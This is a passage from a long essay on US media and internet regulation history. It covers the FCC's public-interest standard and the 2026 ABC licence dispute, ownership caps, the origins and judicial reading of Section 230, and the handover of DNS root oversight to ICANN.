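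This is a better argument than scarcity alone, since it rests on something the government does for broadcasters and not for newspapers. But many owners paid for their channels, either at auction or in the price of a station they bought. ITIF also objects that the government may not make people give up free speech in exchange for a benefit. It cites *Matal v. Tam* (2017), in which the Supreme Court held that the government could not refuse to register trademarks because they were disparaging. And even if the government may attach some conditions to a licence, such as an obligation to air opposing views, it does not follow that it may attach very different ones, such as a penalty for expressing the wrong view.

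### Why *Red Lion* is still in force

The Supreme Court has had several chances to reconsider the scarcity rationale since 1987. In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), cable companies challenged a law that made them carry local television stations. The government asked the Court to apply the lenient test from *Red Lion*, partly because most towns had only one cable company. The Court refused because a cable could carry a great many channels without interference, and it did not consider a company's market power equivalent to the physical limits of radio. It acknowledged that judges and scholars had long criticised the scarcity rationale, but saw no reason to question it in a case about cable. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), it also declined to extend the rationale to the internet.

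Two later cases dealt with swearing and nudity on television. The FCC had long tolerated isolated swear words but changed its policy in 2004. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Court ruled five to four that the agency had adequately explained the change, and it left the First Amendment question to the lower courts. Justice Clarence Thomas voted with the majority but wrote separately that he was open to reconsidering *Red Lion*, whose reasoning he thought had been weak from the start and had weakened further as technology changed. When the dispute returned in 2012, the Court threw out the FCC's findings because the broadcasters had not had fair notice of the new policy, and it again avoided the First Amendment question.

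*Red Lion* therefore survived without the Court reaffirming it after a full argument. Judges prefer to avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on a narrower ground, and the broadcasters in 2012 won without needing a ruling on scarcity. The FCC had also repealed the rule that *Red Lion* upheld, so nobody had a reason to challenge it. The precedent's survival is weak evidence that it is hard to overturn, since a majority of the Court could do so in the first case that required a decision on it.

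### Near-automatic renewal

The public-interest standard made little difference to most stations in these decades. The FCC stopped requiring surveys of local needs from radio stations in 1981 and from television stations in 1984, and in 2017 it stopped requiring stations to keep a main studio near the community they served. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 allowed licences to last up to eight years. It required the FCC to renew a station's licence if the station had served the public interest, committed no serious violations and shown no pattern of abuse, and barred the commission from comparing the station with a rival applicant.

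Stations still had to publish lists of the local issues they covered, offer equal opportunities to candidates, and avoid indecency and dangerous hoaxes. The FCC occasionally sent a license renewal to a hearing, but usually over conduct that had little to do with opinions. It did so in 2016 over a radio contest in which a participant had died, and in 2021 because a station had been silent for long periods.

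The standard mattered more when a company wanted to buy stations. The FCC must find that each licence transfer serves the public interest, so a buyer in a hurry has reason to offer concessions. In 2011, for example, Comcast promised more local news and cheap internet service for poor families when it sought approval to take over NBCUniversal. The FCC could obtain such promises without writing a general rule that a court might review.

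### The news-distortion policy returns

The FCC has had a policy against deliberate distortion of the news since 1969. The policy applies when a station's owner or managers are responsible for the distortion, and a complaint normally needs evidence from outside the broadcast, such as an instruction to a reporter. Between 1969 and 2019 the commission found violations in eight cases, only one after 1985, and it never took away a licence for distortion alone.

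In January 2025 FCC staff dismissed complaints about CBS's editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, the 2024 Democratic presidential candidate, and about ABC's moderation of her debate with Donald Trump. Days later Brendan Carr, Trump's choice as the new chairman, reopened them, but not a petition accusing a Fox station of distortion that favoured Trump. In July the FCC approved the sale of CBS's parent company, Paramount, to Skydance, which had promised in writing to broadcast a range of political viewpoints. Carr presented this promise as a way to root out bias. In November a group of former FCC officials, most of them Republicans, asked him to repeal the policy against news distortion, but he kept it.

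In September 2025, the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel joked about the political reaction to the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, said in an interview that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". ABC suspended Kimmel's show within hours and brought it back the following week. The FCC had issued no order, so ABC had nothing to appeal.

The next threat was more explicit. On 14 March 2026 Trump complained about newspaper headlines on the war with Iran. Carr reposted the complaint and told broadcasters to "correct course" before their renewals came up, according to Bloomberg Government's *FCC's Carr Threatens Broadcast Licenses Over News Coverage* (2026). He added that they had to operate in the public interest and would lose their licences if they did not. The FCC does not license newspapers, so it had no power over the ones Trump had complained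 about.

### Eight ABC licences

On 28 April 2026 the FCC ordered Disney, ABC's parent company, to apply early to renew the licences of all eight of its television stations, including those in New York, Los Angeles and Houston. The renewals were not due to begin until 2028. The FCC linked the order to an investigation of whether Disney's diversity programmes discriminated unlawfully, but the order came a day after Trump called for ABC to fire Kimmel.

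The FCC issued its notice on public-interest obligations a month later. It listed early renewal among the penalties it could impose and cited the order against Disney as an example. The commission was also examining *The View*, an ABC talk show. ABC had asked it to confirm that the programme counted as a news interview, which would exempt the show from the equal-opportunities rule for candidates.

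Disney sued in August, arguing that the early review was retaliation for protected speech. To win, it must show that its speech was protected, that the government's action was serious enough to deter an ordinary speaker, and that the government acted because of the speech. At a hearing on 6 October, ABC's lawyer compared the review to a guillotine hanging over the network, according to PBS News' *ABC and Trump's FCC battle in federal court over free speech* (2026).

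ABC said that the pressure was already changing its decisions, and NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) gives some of its examples. Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, went on YouTube instead of television, and *The View* stopped inviting candidates before the November elections. In July ABC streamed a presidential address online but kept it off its television network. Its lawyers said it would not have done this without the pressure.

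On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington granted a preliminary injunction against the early review. *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (Commander, 2026) quotes her conclusion that this was "not a close case". The judge counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences. She reasoned that losing a licence was so serious that even the start of an early review could frighten a broadcaster into silence. She relied on the review's timing and on public statements by Trump and Carr to determine the reason for it.

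The ruling is preliminary, and Carr has said that the FCC will appeal (Butts, 2026, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*). An appeals court could uphold the injunction without ruling on scarcity, because a licence holder can have weaker speech rights than a newspaper and still have the right not to be punished for mocking the president.

### Carr's case and his critics'

Carr presents his policy as enforcing an old bargain. Congress attached the public-interest duty to broadcasting almost a century ago, and nobody has to accept a licence. In his view, the deregulation of the 1980s removed particular procedures but left the duty in place. The FCC's notice cites court rulings that the power to license in the public interest includes the power to consider programmes, and quotes *Red Lion* that refusing a licence on public-interest grounds "is not a denial of free speech". Carr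 also says that stations should answer to their own communities and not to national networks, a concern the FCC shared in 1941 when it restricted network contracts.

In the ABC dispute, the FCC denied using the discrimination inquiry as a pretext for retaliation, according to Law360's *FCC Denies Retaliatory Pretext In ABC License Renewal Probe*. The agency had not decided whether to renew any of the licences, and the Communications Act has its own procedure for appealing against FCC decisions, so Carr accused Disney of suing "at the wrong time in the wrong court" (Hearn, 2026, *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’*). AliKhan rejected the argument that she had to wait and issued an injunction, which an FCC spokesperson called "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law".

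One critic, ITIF, wants the Supreme Court to overrule *Red Lion* and end all regulation of what broadcasters say. Others accept the precedent but think Carr misreads it. They argue that *Red Lion* allowed the FCC to make stations carry more views but gave it no authority to punish a view it disliked. Section 326 still forbids censorship, and Justice Frankfurter wrote in 1943 that the FCC could not choose between applicants based on their political opinions. Stations also cannot know in advance what will count as distortion or as a failure to serve the public.

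Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, has called the actions against Disney a campaign of censorship and control. After the injunction, she described the FCC as a "paper tiger" whose threats collapse when a broadcaster fights them. *Carr Defends Severs as Gomez Seeks Hard Limits on FCC* (Coats, 2026) reports that she called for a defined public-interest standard in November. Carr had suggested a formal FCC proceeding on what the phrase means in December 2024.

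Carr has more precedent on his side than his critics tend to admit. Courts upheld the removal of Brinkley from the air in 1931 and Shuler in 1932 for what they had broadcast, and no court has overruled those decisions. But the Radio Commission acted against each man after a hearing on his own record, whereas Carr's warnings in March named no station or broadcast. The FCC also justified the ABC review as an inquiry into employment practices, not programmes, which is odd if the purpose was to enforce the duties described in the May notice.

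Gomez's "paper tiger" also seems too reassuring. Disney could afford a long lawsuit, yet it changed its programmes before it won. A small station owner who needs approval for a sale might reasonably avoid the subject of Trump altogether. Short licences gave officials influence over early radio stations. Eight-year licences largely removed that influence, but reviewing them early restores it.

### Scarce channels and plentiful media

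While the FCC was defending its power over programmes, it was relaxing its limits on who could own stations. In March 2026 it approved Nexstar's $6.2 billion purchase of Tegna; both companies owned local television stations. The FCC reasoned that applying its ownership rules strictly would defeat their purpose, because local stations needed to be larger to compete in the modern media market and bargain with the networks. The D.C. Circuit declined to block the approval while lawsuits continued, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Says It Won't Block FCC OK Of Nexstar-Tegna Deal*.

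On 6 August the commission voted two to one to repeal the national ownership cap, which stopped any company from owning television stations that together reached more than 39 percent of US households. In its announcement, the FCC (2026) pointed out that streaming services reach over 80 percent of American adults and have no such limit. The repeal takes effect on 11 January 2027.

The FCC had created the first ownership limit in 1941 under the public-interest standard, and the number has changed many times since.

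| Year | Limit on one owner's television stations | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 3 stations | FCC |
| 1944 | 5 stations | FCC |
| 1954 | 7 stations | FCC |
| 1984–85 | 12 stations, reaching at most 25% of households | FCC, after Congress blocked a plan to phase out the limit |
| 1996 | 35% of households | Congress |
| 2003 | 45% of households | FCC |
| 2004 | 39% of households | Congress |
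| 2026 | No fixed limit, from January 2027 | FCC |

The percentages are less strict than they look. The FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026), a draft of the repeal order, explains that stations on the UHF band count as reaching only half the households in their area. A company that owned only UHF stations could therefore reach 78 percent of households under the 39 percent cap. The discount dates from a time when UHF signals were weaker than others.

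Whether the FCC could repeal the cap depends on how a 2004 law is read. In that law, Congress told the commission to "modify its rules" to set the limit at 39 percent. The FCC reads this as an instruction about one of its own rules, which it may modify again. Gomez (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, disagrees, quoting Tom DeLay, a Republican leader who negotiated the 2004 compromise, who called the cap "a statute, not a suggestion". She says Congress also removed the cap from the FCC's periodic reviews, gave companies that exceeded it two years to comply, and barred the commission from using forbearance, its power to decline to enforce parts of a statute. She argues that this last provision would have been pointless if the cap were only an agency rule.

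Gomez's reading explains more of the 2004 law, though Congress could have prevented the dispute by stating the limit as a prohibition. Congress had left the same uncertainty in 1959, when it mentioned the Fairness Doctrine without clearly requiring it. Jacobson (2026), in *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*, reports that opponents have now challenged the repeal in the Ninth Circuit and the D.C. Circuit.

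The commission also planned to vote in December on its limits on how many stations a company may own in one market. *FCC Will Vote on Ownership Rules in December* (McLane, 2026) describes a proposal to turn these limits into "baselines", which the FCC could let a company exceed if a deal served the public interest.

The FCC's claims about scarcity and plenty are awkward to combine, though they do not strictly contradict each other. There can be too few television channels for everyone who wants to run one even when viewers have thousands of other things to watch. But if streaming has given audiences so many sources that it no longer matters much how many stations one company owns, it is hard to see why officials need to protect those audiences from an ABC comedian. The FCC was more consistent in 1984 and 1985, when it used the growth of media to argue against both the ownership limits and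 the Fairness Doctrine.

The policies of 2026 all give the commission more discretion. A 39 percent cap applies equally to every company, whatever its stations broadcast. Under case-by-case review, each buyer has to persuade the commissioners that its deal is in the public interest, and may offer promises such as Skydance's about political viewpoints.

### What remains of the choice made in 1934

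The wording of the public-interest standard has lasted best. Congress has rewritten much of the Communications Act, but broadcasters must still serve an undefined "public interest, convenience, and necessity". The FCC has also survived, although Congress reduced it from seven seats to five in the 1980s and only three commissioners were serving in November 2026.

The official interpretation of the public-interest standard has changed repeatedly, on both fairness and ownership. The constitutional part has been steadier, since the Supreme Court has kept the scarcity rationale for broadcasting and refused to apply it elsewhere. In an example of drift, that rationale covered a shrinking share of what Americans watch and hear as audiences moved to cable and the internet.

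Practice has changed too. The law still says that nobody owns a frequency, but in an auction that ended in 2017 the government paid broadcasters about $10 billion to give up channels, many of which it had handed out free. Commercial stations kept the dominance that the Senate had protected in 1934. The FCC eventually reserved channels for educational broadcasters on the new FM band in 1945 and in television in 1952, where it had far fewer established stations to displace.

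The standard's vagueness probably helped it last. A commission could cite it to justify either stricter rules or abolishing them, so neither side needed Congress to replace it. A precise definition of the kind Gomez wants would limit whoever holds the majority, so the commissioners with the votes to adopt one have the least reason to do so.

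## 1991–2008: Section 230 is enacted and courts read it broadly

Nobody needed a licence to run an online service, so Congress could not attach a public-interest duty to one. Its early choice for the internet was whether a person defamed by a user's post could sue the company that carried it. American law already had two rules for print. A newspaper that repeats a libel is liable as if it had written it. A bookshop or library is liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel, since otherwise it would have to read everything on its shelves. Section 230 grew out of two New York cases in which judges had to decide which rule applied to an online service.

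### CompuServe and Prodigy

CompuServe sold its subscribers access to news, databases and discussion forums. It had hired another firm to manage its journalism forum, which carried a gossip newsletter called Rumorville. Cubby, a competitor of Rumorville, sued CompuServe over what the newsletter had published about it. In October 1991 Judge Peter Leisure, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, ruled for CompuServe. He compared the service to a library and held that it could be liable only if it "knew or had reason to know" of the statements. In *The CompuServe Case* (1992), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, welcomed the decision as a possible model for other courts, but noted in passing that the reasoning did not cover Prodigy, a competing service that controlled what its users posted.

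Prodigy advertised itself as a service for families. Its software checked every post for offensive language, and its "Board Leaders" could delete posts for reasons such as bad taste. Anonymous posts on its financial board accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud, and the firm sued for $200 million. Prodigy replied that nobody could read the 60,000 messages its users posted each day. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, Ain (1995) nevertheless ruled that Prodigy was a publisher because it had made a "conscious choice" to gain the benefits of editorial control. If customers wanted a family service, he reasoned, the market would pay Prodigy for the extra legal risk.

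The ruling came from a trial court and did not bind other judges. Stratton Oakmont later settled, and according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, it agreed not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to have the ruling overturned. Still, a company that read the two decisions together would conclude that deleting some offensive posts was legally riskier than deleting none.

### Two approaches in one Act

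Congress was more worried about pornography than about libel. In February 1995 Senator James Exon of Nebraska introduced the Communications Decency Act, which would make it a crime to send or show indecent material to minors online, and the Senate added it to a large telecommunications bill. Representatives Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wanted parents and companies to screen material instead, and they offered an amendment in the House on 4 August.

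The debate on the amendment was allotted twenty minutes (Congressional Record, 1995). Cox called the Prodigy ruling "backward" because it punished a company for helping parents, and he warned against turning the FCC into a "Federal Computer Commission". Wyden pointed to filtering software that parents could already buy. Nobody claimed the ten minutes reserved for opponents, and the amendment passed by 420 votes to 4.

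The same day, the House also approved new speech crimes like Exon's. *House Adopts Exon-Like Speech Crimes, Also Adopts Cox/Wyden Amendment* (1995) explains that they were in a package with some forty unrelated changes, so most members probably voted for the package for other reasons. Negotiators from the two chambers kept both approaches but removed a sentence from the Cox–Wyden amendment that would have denied the FCC any authority over the internet. Representative Edward Markey had worried that this ban went beyond content and would limit Congress's options if telephone and cable services merged with the internet. The combined Act became law on 8 February 1996.

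In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the Act's rules on indecent material in *Reno v. ACLU*. The government had relied partly on broadcasting cases. Justice John Paul Stevens replied that those cases depended on conditions peculiar to broadcasting, including a long history of regulation and a shortage of frequencies when it began. The internet had no such shortage, since anyone with a telephone line could reach a large audience cheaply. The Court therefore gave online speech the same strong protection as print. The criminal penalties for indecency had lasted sixteen months. Section 230, which Congress had passed with them to protect companies that screened material voluntarily, was not at issue in the case and stayed in force, as did older laws against obscenity.

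### What Section 230 provides

The operative part, paragraph (c)(1), bars courts from treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The definitions in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* cover websites, internet access companies and libraries with public computers. But a company gets no protection for information it was responsible for creating or developing, even "in part".

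Paragraph (c)(2) protects a service from liability for restricting, in good faith, material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. It also protects companies that supply filtering tools.

If a diner falsely writes on a review site that a restaurant serves rotten fish, the restaurant can sue the diner but not the site. Paragraph (c)(2) protects the site from a lawsuit by the diner if it deletes the review in good faith. But if the site's staff add a headline calling the restaurant's owner a poisoner, the owner can sue the site over the headline.

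Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, intellectual property law or laws on the privacy of communications. States may enforce their own laws only if those laws are consistent with Section 230. Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018.

None of these provisions states what happens when the restaurant owner tells the site that the review is false and the site leaves it up.

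### Zeran v. America Online

On 25 April 1995, six days after a bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. Buyers were to call "Ken" at a number that belonged to Kenneth Zeran, who ran a business from his home in Seattle and had nothing to do with the shirts. Zeran asked AOL for help, and an employee promised to remove the post but refused to publish a retraction. Similar posts soon appeared. By 30 April Zeran was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. Then a radio announcer in Oklahoma City read out the number, and Zeran received many death threats. He could not change the number because his customers used it.

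Zeran sued AOL in April 1996, two months after Section 230 became law, but did not sue the unidentified person who had posted the advertisements. His lawyers argued that Congress had protected services only from being treated as *publishers*, and that AOL could still be liable as a *distributor*, like a bookshop that keeps selling a book after learning that it contains a libel. CompuServe could have been liable under the same rule in 1991 if it had known about the statements in Rumorville.

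In November 1997 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, rejected this narrower reading in *Zeran v. America Online*. Wilkinson (1997) wrote for a unanimous panel of three that defamation law treats a distributor as one kind of publisher, since nobody can commit defamation without publishing something. A service that receives a complaint has to decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw the post, which is a publisher's decision. The court therefore held that Section 230 barred lawsuits over a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", even if the service knew about the post.

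He also argued on practical grounds that a service liable after notice would have to investigate each complaint quickly and make a legal judgment about it. Since it could be sued for keeping a post but not for deleting one, it would tend to delete whatever anyone complained about. It would also have a reason to stop screening posts, because its staff would keep finding ones for which it might then be liable.

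The best argument for Wilkinson's reading is that Cox and Wyden wanted companies to screen for offensive material, and the narrower reading would have made screening risky again. But Zeran's reading was also reasonable. The Prodigy ruling had contrasted publishers with distributors, and Congress was responding to that ruling when it used the word "publisher". Goldman's *47 USC 230's Legislative History* reprints the official explanation of the final bill, which describes overruling the Prodigy decision as one specific purpose and does not discuss complaints from victims. Cox had also told the House about the CompuServe ruling without objecting to the standard it applied.

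Section 230's opening findings praise the internet as a forum for political discourse, and its policy statement calls for a market free of regulation. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* is therefore too strong in its criticism that Wilkinson went beyond the statute by attributing to Congress a general aim of promoting free speech. Wilkinson's prediction of an "impossible burden" has held up less well. In 1998 Congress adopted a system for copyright in which services keep their protection by removing material after a valid notice, and in 2000 the European Union adopted a broader rule based on what a service knows. Such systems do lead to unjustified removals, as he expected, but large services have operated under them for decades.

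### Other courts follow

*Zeran* was the first federal appeals court ruling on Section 230. Courts elsewhere were free to disagree with it, but the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) lists five other federal appeals courts that had largely adopted its reasoning by 2008. The Seventh Circuit rejected part of that reasoning that year but still ruled for Craigslist, which had carried discriminatory housing advertisements written by its users.

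State courts also adopted the broad reading. The Florida Supreme Court accepted in *Doe v. AOL* that Section 230 ruled out distributor liability. A California appeals court adopted the narrower reading in a case about a woman who had reposted another person's attack on a doctor, but the California Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* in 2006. The protection therefore covered individuals as well as companies when they passed on other people's words.

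Judges also applied Section 230 to claims that had little to do with libel. In 2008 the Fifth Circuit dismissed a girl's negligence suit against MySpace. She had met an older teenager through the site, and he later assaulted her. She argued that the site should have had basic safety measures. The judges thought this was another way of blaming MySpace for publishing the messages between her and the teenager.

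Ardia, in *Free Speech Savior or Shield for Scoundrels*, studied the first thirteen years of decisions and found that more than a third of the claims against online services survived a Section 230 defence. But nearly all the federal rulings came before trial, so services that won avoided much of the expense of litigation.

### The limit set in Roommates.com

Roommates.com matched people who wanted to share a home. It made every new user answer questions about sex, sexual orientation and children, and state what they wanted in a roommate. Two fair housing groups sued, arguing that the site was helping people discriminate illegally. The site replied that its users had supplied the answers.

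In April 2008 the Ninth Circuit ruled against the site by eight votes to three. The opinion in the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008) distinguished between three parts of the website:

- **The questions.** The company had written them itself, so Section 230 did not apply.
- **The profiles and searches.** Users had to choose from answers the company had prepared, and the site used those answers to decide which listings people saw. The company had therefore helped to develop the information.
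- **The comments box.** Users could write whatever they liked in an empty space, and the company was not liable for what they wrote.

Under Judge Alex Kozinski's test, a site loses protection if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". A general search engine would normally keep its protection, because it offers the same neutral tool for lawful and unlawful searches. The test narrowed the protection but did not make sites liable again for unlawful content once they had been notified of it. Roommates.com eventually won the case in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit decided that the housing law did not apply to choosing a roommate.

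### How much Congress decided

| Part of the rule | Who decided it |
|---|---|
| Screening some posts does not make a service the publisher of the rest | Congress, 1996 |
| A service may remove objectionable material in good faith | Congress, 1996 |
| There is no national ban on showing minors indecent material online | Supreme Court, 1997 |
| A service is not liable for a post even after a complaint | Fourth Circuit, 1997 |
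| A service loses protection if it helps to make the content illegal | Congress in outline, 1996; Ninth Circuit in detail, 2008 |

Under Zeran's reading of Section 230, Prodigy could still have deleted posts safely, and no service would have been liable for a libel it had no reason to know about. Congress had clearly chosen those two protections. Twenty-one months after Congress acted, two appeals judges and a visiting trial judge on the Fourth Circuit added protection for posts that a service knows about and decides to keep, which is a large part of what made American law unusual. They were completing a choice that Congress had left unfinished rather than converting an old rule to a new use, since there was no earlier practice under Section 230.

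Congress had opportunities to correct the courts. It amended Section 230 in October 1998, adding a duty to tell customers about parental controls, but did not address the question of notice. In 2002 a House committee report described the courts' interpretation as correct and cited *Zeran*. That report makes it harder to argue that the judges had defied Congress, although Congress did not vote on it.

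The broad reading probably lasted in part because Congress had not put an agency in charge of interpreting Section 230. Three or four FCC commissioners could abandon the Fairness Doctrine in 1987, but opponents of the broad reading had to persuade one court after another to depart from *Zeran* or get a bill through Congress.

### Who relied on the broad reading

AOL did much of the early work of defending Section 230 in court. It was the defendant in *Zeran*, in the Florida case, and in two of the later federal appeals, and its lawyers became specialists in the statute. Patrick Carome, who argued *Zeran* for AOL, was still writing about Section 230 thirteen years later, when *Fourth Circuit Augments Protections* (Carome, Jain and Coleman, 2010) called *Zeran* a landmark.

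By then a much larger industry depended on other people's posts. Facebook, YouTube and Yelp all started after 1997 and could grow without a lawyer assessing every complaint about a user. Newspapers also benefited, because they could be liable for a reader's letter in print but not for the same letter on their websites. Civil liberties groups defended the protection because they expected that, without it, companies afraid of being sued would delete lawful speech. The ACLU of Northern California's *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommate.com* describes a brief arguing that the site should be liable for its own conduct but not for its users' words. EFF's *Section 230* (2025) presents the law as the protection behind services from email to Etsy and Reddit.

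The people who lost under the broad reading were harder to organise. Someone like Zeran usually needs the law once, after the damage is done, and has no reason to join a campaign beforehand. The fair housing groups were permanent organisations that could pursue a case for years, and they won the most important limit of the period. Copyright owners had money and lobbyists, and they did even better. Congress exempted intellectual property from Section 230 at the start, and two years later it gave copyright owners the notice system that Zeran had wanted for libel.

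## 1997–2016: A temporary American role in internet names lasts eighteen years

Congress put no agency in charge of Section 230. The domain name system did have a federal supervisor for eighteen years although, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* points out, no law gave the government authority to supervise it. The government's power came from contracts. It had paid for the research network from which the internet grew, and it was still paying the people who kept the central records when businesses began to depend on those records. In July 1997 President Clinton told the Commerce Department to privatise the system. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) planned to withdraw by September 2000 but did not do so until October 2016.

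### From a name to an address

Computers on the internet find each other by number, and the domain name system translates names into those numbers. GAO's *Department of Commerce--Property Implications of Proposed Transition of U.S. Government Oversight* (2016), a legal opinion from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, uses its own website as an example. Someone types www.gao.gov, and the browser needs the number 161.203.16.77. The lookup works from the right-hand end of the name:

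1. The browser sends the name to a resolver, a computer that handles lookups and usually belongs to the user's internet provider.
2. The resolver queries a root server, which returns the addresses of the servers for .gov.
3. The resolver queries a .gov server, which returns the addresses of the servers for gao.gov.
4. The resolver queries one of those, receives the number and passes it to the browser.

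Resolvers store recent answers, so most lookups skip some of these steps.

The root servers all hold copies of one short public file, the root zone. It lists every top-level domain, such as .gov, .com or Canada's .ca, with its operator and the addresses of its servers. If .ca disappeared from the file, names ending in .ca would stop working as the stored answers expired. No law requires anyone to use this file. But if some operators switched to a different one, the same name could lead to different places, so each operator has a strong reason to use the same file as the rest, just as Arthur's drivers had to keep to the same side of the road.

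Until 2016 every change to the root zone went through three organisations. If the operator of .ca wanted to add a server, it sent a request to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit. ICANN checked the request against its policies and forwarded it to NTIA. NTIA confirmed that ICANN had followed its own procedures, but did not judge whether the change was a good idea. It then authorised the change, and Verisign, the company that runs .com, edited the root zone file and distributed it to the root servers. ICANN's part of this work, along with keeping similar records for numerical addresses and technical codes, is known as the IANA functions.

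### Jon Postel's list

Jon Postel did much of this work in the internet's early decades. He began keeping the list of names and addresses as a graduate student in Los Angeles, and continued at the University of Southern California under contracts with the Defense Department's research agency. NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), the policy statement usually called the White Paper, described IANA as "a function more than an entity". Network Solutions, a company that registered .com names under an agreement with the National Science Foundation, kept the master copy of the root zone in Virginia.

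In late January 1998 Postel emailed eight of the twelve organisations that ran the other root servers and told them to copy the file from his university's machine instead. They did, according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Remembering Jon Postel* (2012). Users noticed nothing, because the two copies were identical. Postel had not told Network Solutions or the government, and Ira Magaziner, Clinton's adviser on internet policy, phoned him angrily. Postel ended the redirection in early February and called it a test of how the servers could move to new management, Tech Monitor reported.

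Veterans of the period still argue about Postel's motives on an internet history mailing list. One message, *DNS root redirection test*, defends the redirection as a contingency plan in case Network Solutions broke away with the master copy. Another, *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*, describes it as fundamentally political and cites a taped interview in which Magaziner said Postel had suggested the word "test" to save face. Both accounts could be true. Either way, Postel had no formal authority to move the root servers, but he was able to move most of them because their operators trusted him.

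That October the government made Network Solutions agree to get its written approval before changing the root zone file. This gave the government firm control of the file in the same year that it promised to give it up.

### A deadline without legal force

NTIA published a draft plan on 30 January 1998, during Postel's test, and the White Paper in June. NTIA said it was withdrawing because Network Solutions had no competitors in selling the most popular names, trademark owners were fighting over names, a growing share of users lived abroad, and research agencies were an odd choice to manage a commercial network. It invited the internet's users and businesses to form a nonprofit corporation to take over, and it ruled out management by governments or the United Nations. It hoped to finish before 2000 and called 30 September 2000 an "outside" date, provided the new corporation was stable by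 then.

The draft had been a proposed regulation. After receiving more than 650 comments, NTIA turned it into a statement of policy with no legal force. Nobody could sue to enforce the deadline, and officials did not have to amend a regulation when they missed it.

The new corporation was ICANN. Postel died in October 1998, just before ICANN signed its first agreement with the Commerce Department. Several overlapping agreements followed.

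| Agreement | Years | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of Understanding, then Joint Project Agreement, with ICANN | 1998–2009 | Prepare ICANN to manage the system independently |
| Affirmation of Commitments with ICANN | 2009–2017 | Subject ICANN to regular reviews; either side could leave |
| IANA functions contracts with ICANN | 2000–2016 | Have ICANN keep the records, with NTIA approving changes to the root zone |
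| Cooperative agreement with Network Solutions, later Verisign | 1993 to the present | Maintain the root zone (until 2016) and limit .com prices |

The department had changed its mind before the deadline arrived. According to an official finding from 2000, quoted in Rosenzweig's *Legal Limits on the Transfer of Control to ICANN*, the department had "no plans to transfer the root server system". ICANN was new and quarrelsome, while the existing arrangement worked, so extending an agreement was always the safer choice for the officials responsible.

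Foreign objections made American officials more cautious. Many governments disliked one country having a special role, and some wanted to move it to a UN agency, the International Telecommunication Union. The officials feared that those governments would take over any role the United States gave up. In June 2005, ahead of a UN summit on the subject, the Bush administration announced that the United States would keep its role in authorising changes to the root zone. The House backed this position in November by 423 votes to 0.

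Officials later played down this change of policy. In 2016 the government told a court that it had been moving towards privatisation since 1997, and Kehl (2015) told a House committee that the handover was the "logical culmination" of the 1998 plan. The idea did date from the late 1990s, but in 2005 the government's stated policy was to keep its role.

### What the American role was worth

NTIA never refused a change to the root zone. Its approval was mostly clerical, but supporters valued it as a safeguard in case ICANN went bankrupt or came under one group's control. The dispute over .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography, suggests that NTIA's role also gave Washington some informal influence.

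The company ICM Registry applied to run the .xxx domain in 2004, and ICANN's board agreed to negotiate a contract in June 2005. American conservative groups organised a letter-writing campaign against the domain. In August the head of NTIA wrote to ICANN that the Commerce Department had received nearly 6,000 letters and emails, and asked for more time to consider them. ICANN delayed, then rejected the application in 2006 and again in 2007. Other governments had objected too, so the American letter may not have been decisive. But only the American government could keep the domain out of the root zone or give ICANN's contract to somebody else.

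ICM challenged the rejection, and in 2010 an independent panel found that ICANN had not applied its own policies fairly. ICANN's board approved .xxx in March 2011. American officials disapproved of the domain, but NTIA authorised it within weeks. A veto was hard to use because it would have confirmed what foreign critics said about American control.

The threat to replace ICANN was more practical. In 2011 NTIA put the IANA contract out to tender instead of renewing it, and in March 2012 it rejected all the bids as inadequate. ICANN had to bid again before it won the contract that July.

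### The handover

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the scale of American electronic surveillance. The disclosures made American stewardship of any part of the internet harder to defend, even though NTIA's role gave it no access to anyone's messages. In October the leaders of ICANN and the internet's other technical bodies met in Montevideo and called for faster globalisation of the IANA functions.

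On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it would hand over its role if ICANN could organise an acceptable plan. The plan needed broad support and had to strengthen the "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers, users and governments make policy together. It also had to keep the system secure and stable, meet the needs of those who relied on the IANA functions, and keep the internet open. NTIA would not accept a government or an intergovernmental body as its replacement. CircleID (2014) reported that the head of the International Telecommunication Union welcomed the announcement, while the scholar Milton Mueller warned that the internet community would need new ways to keep ICANN in check.

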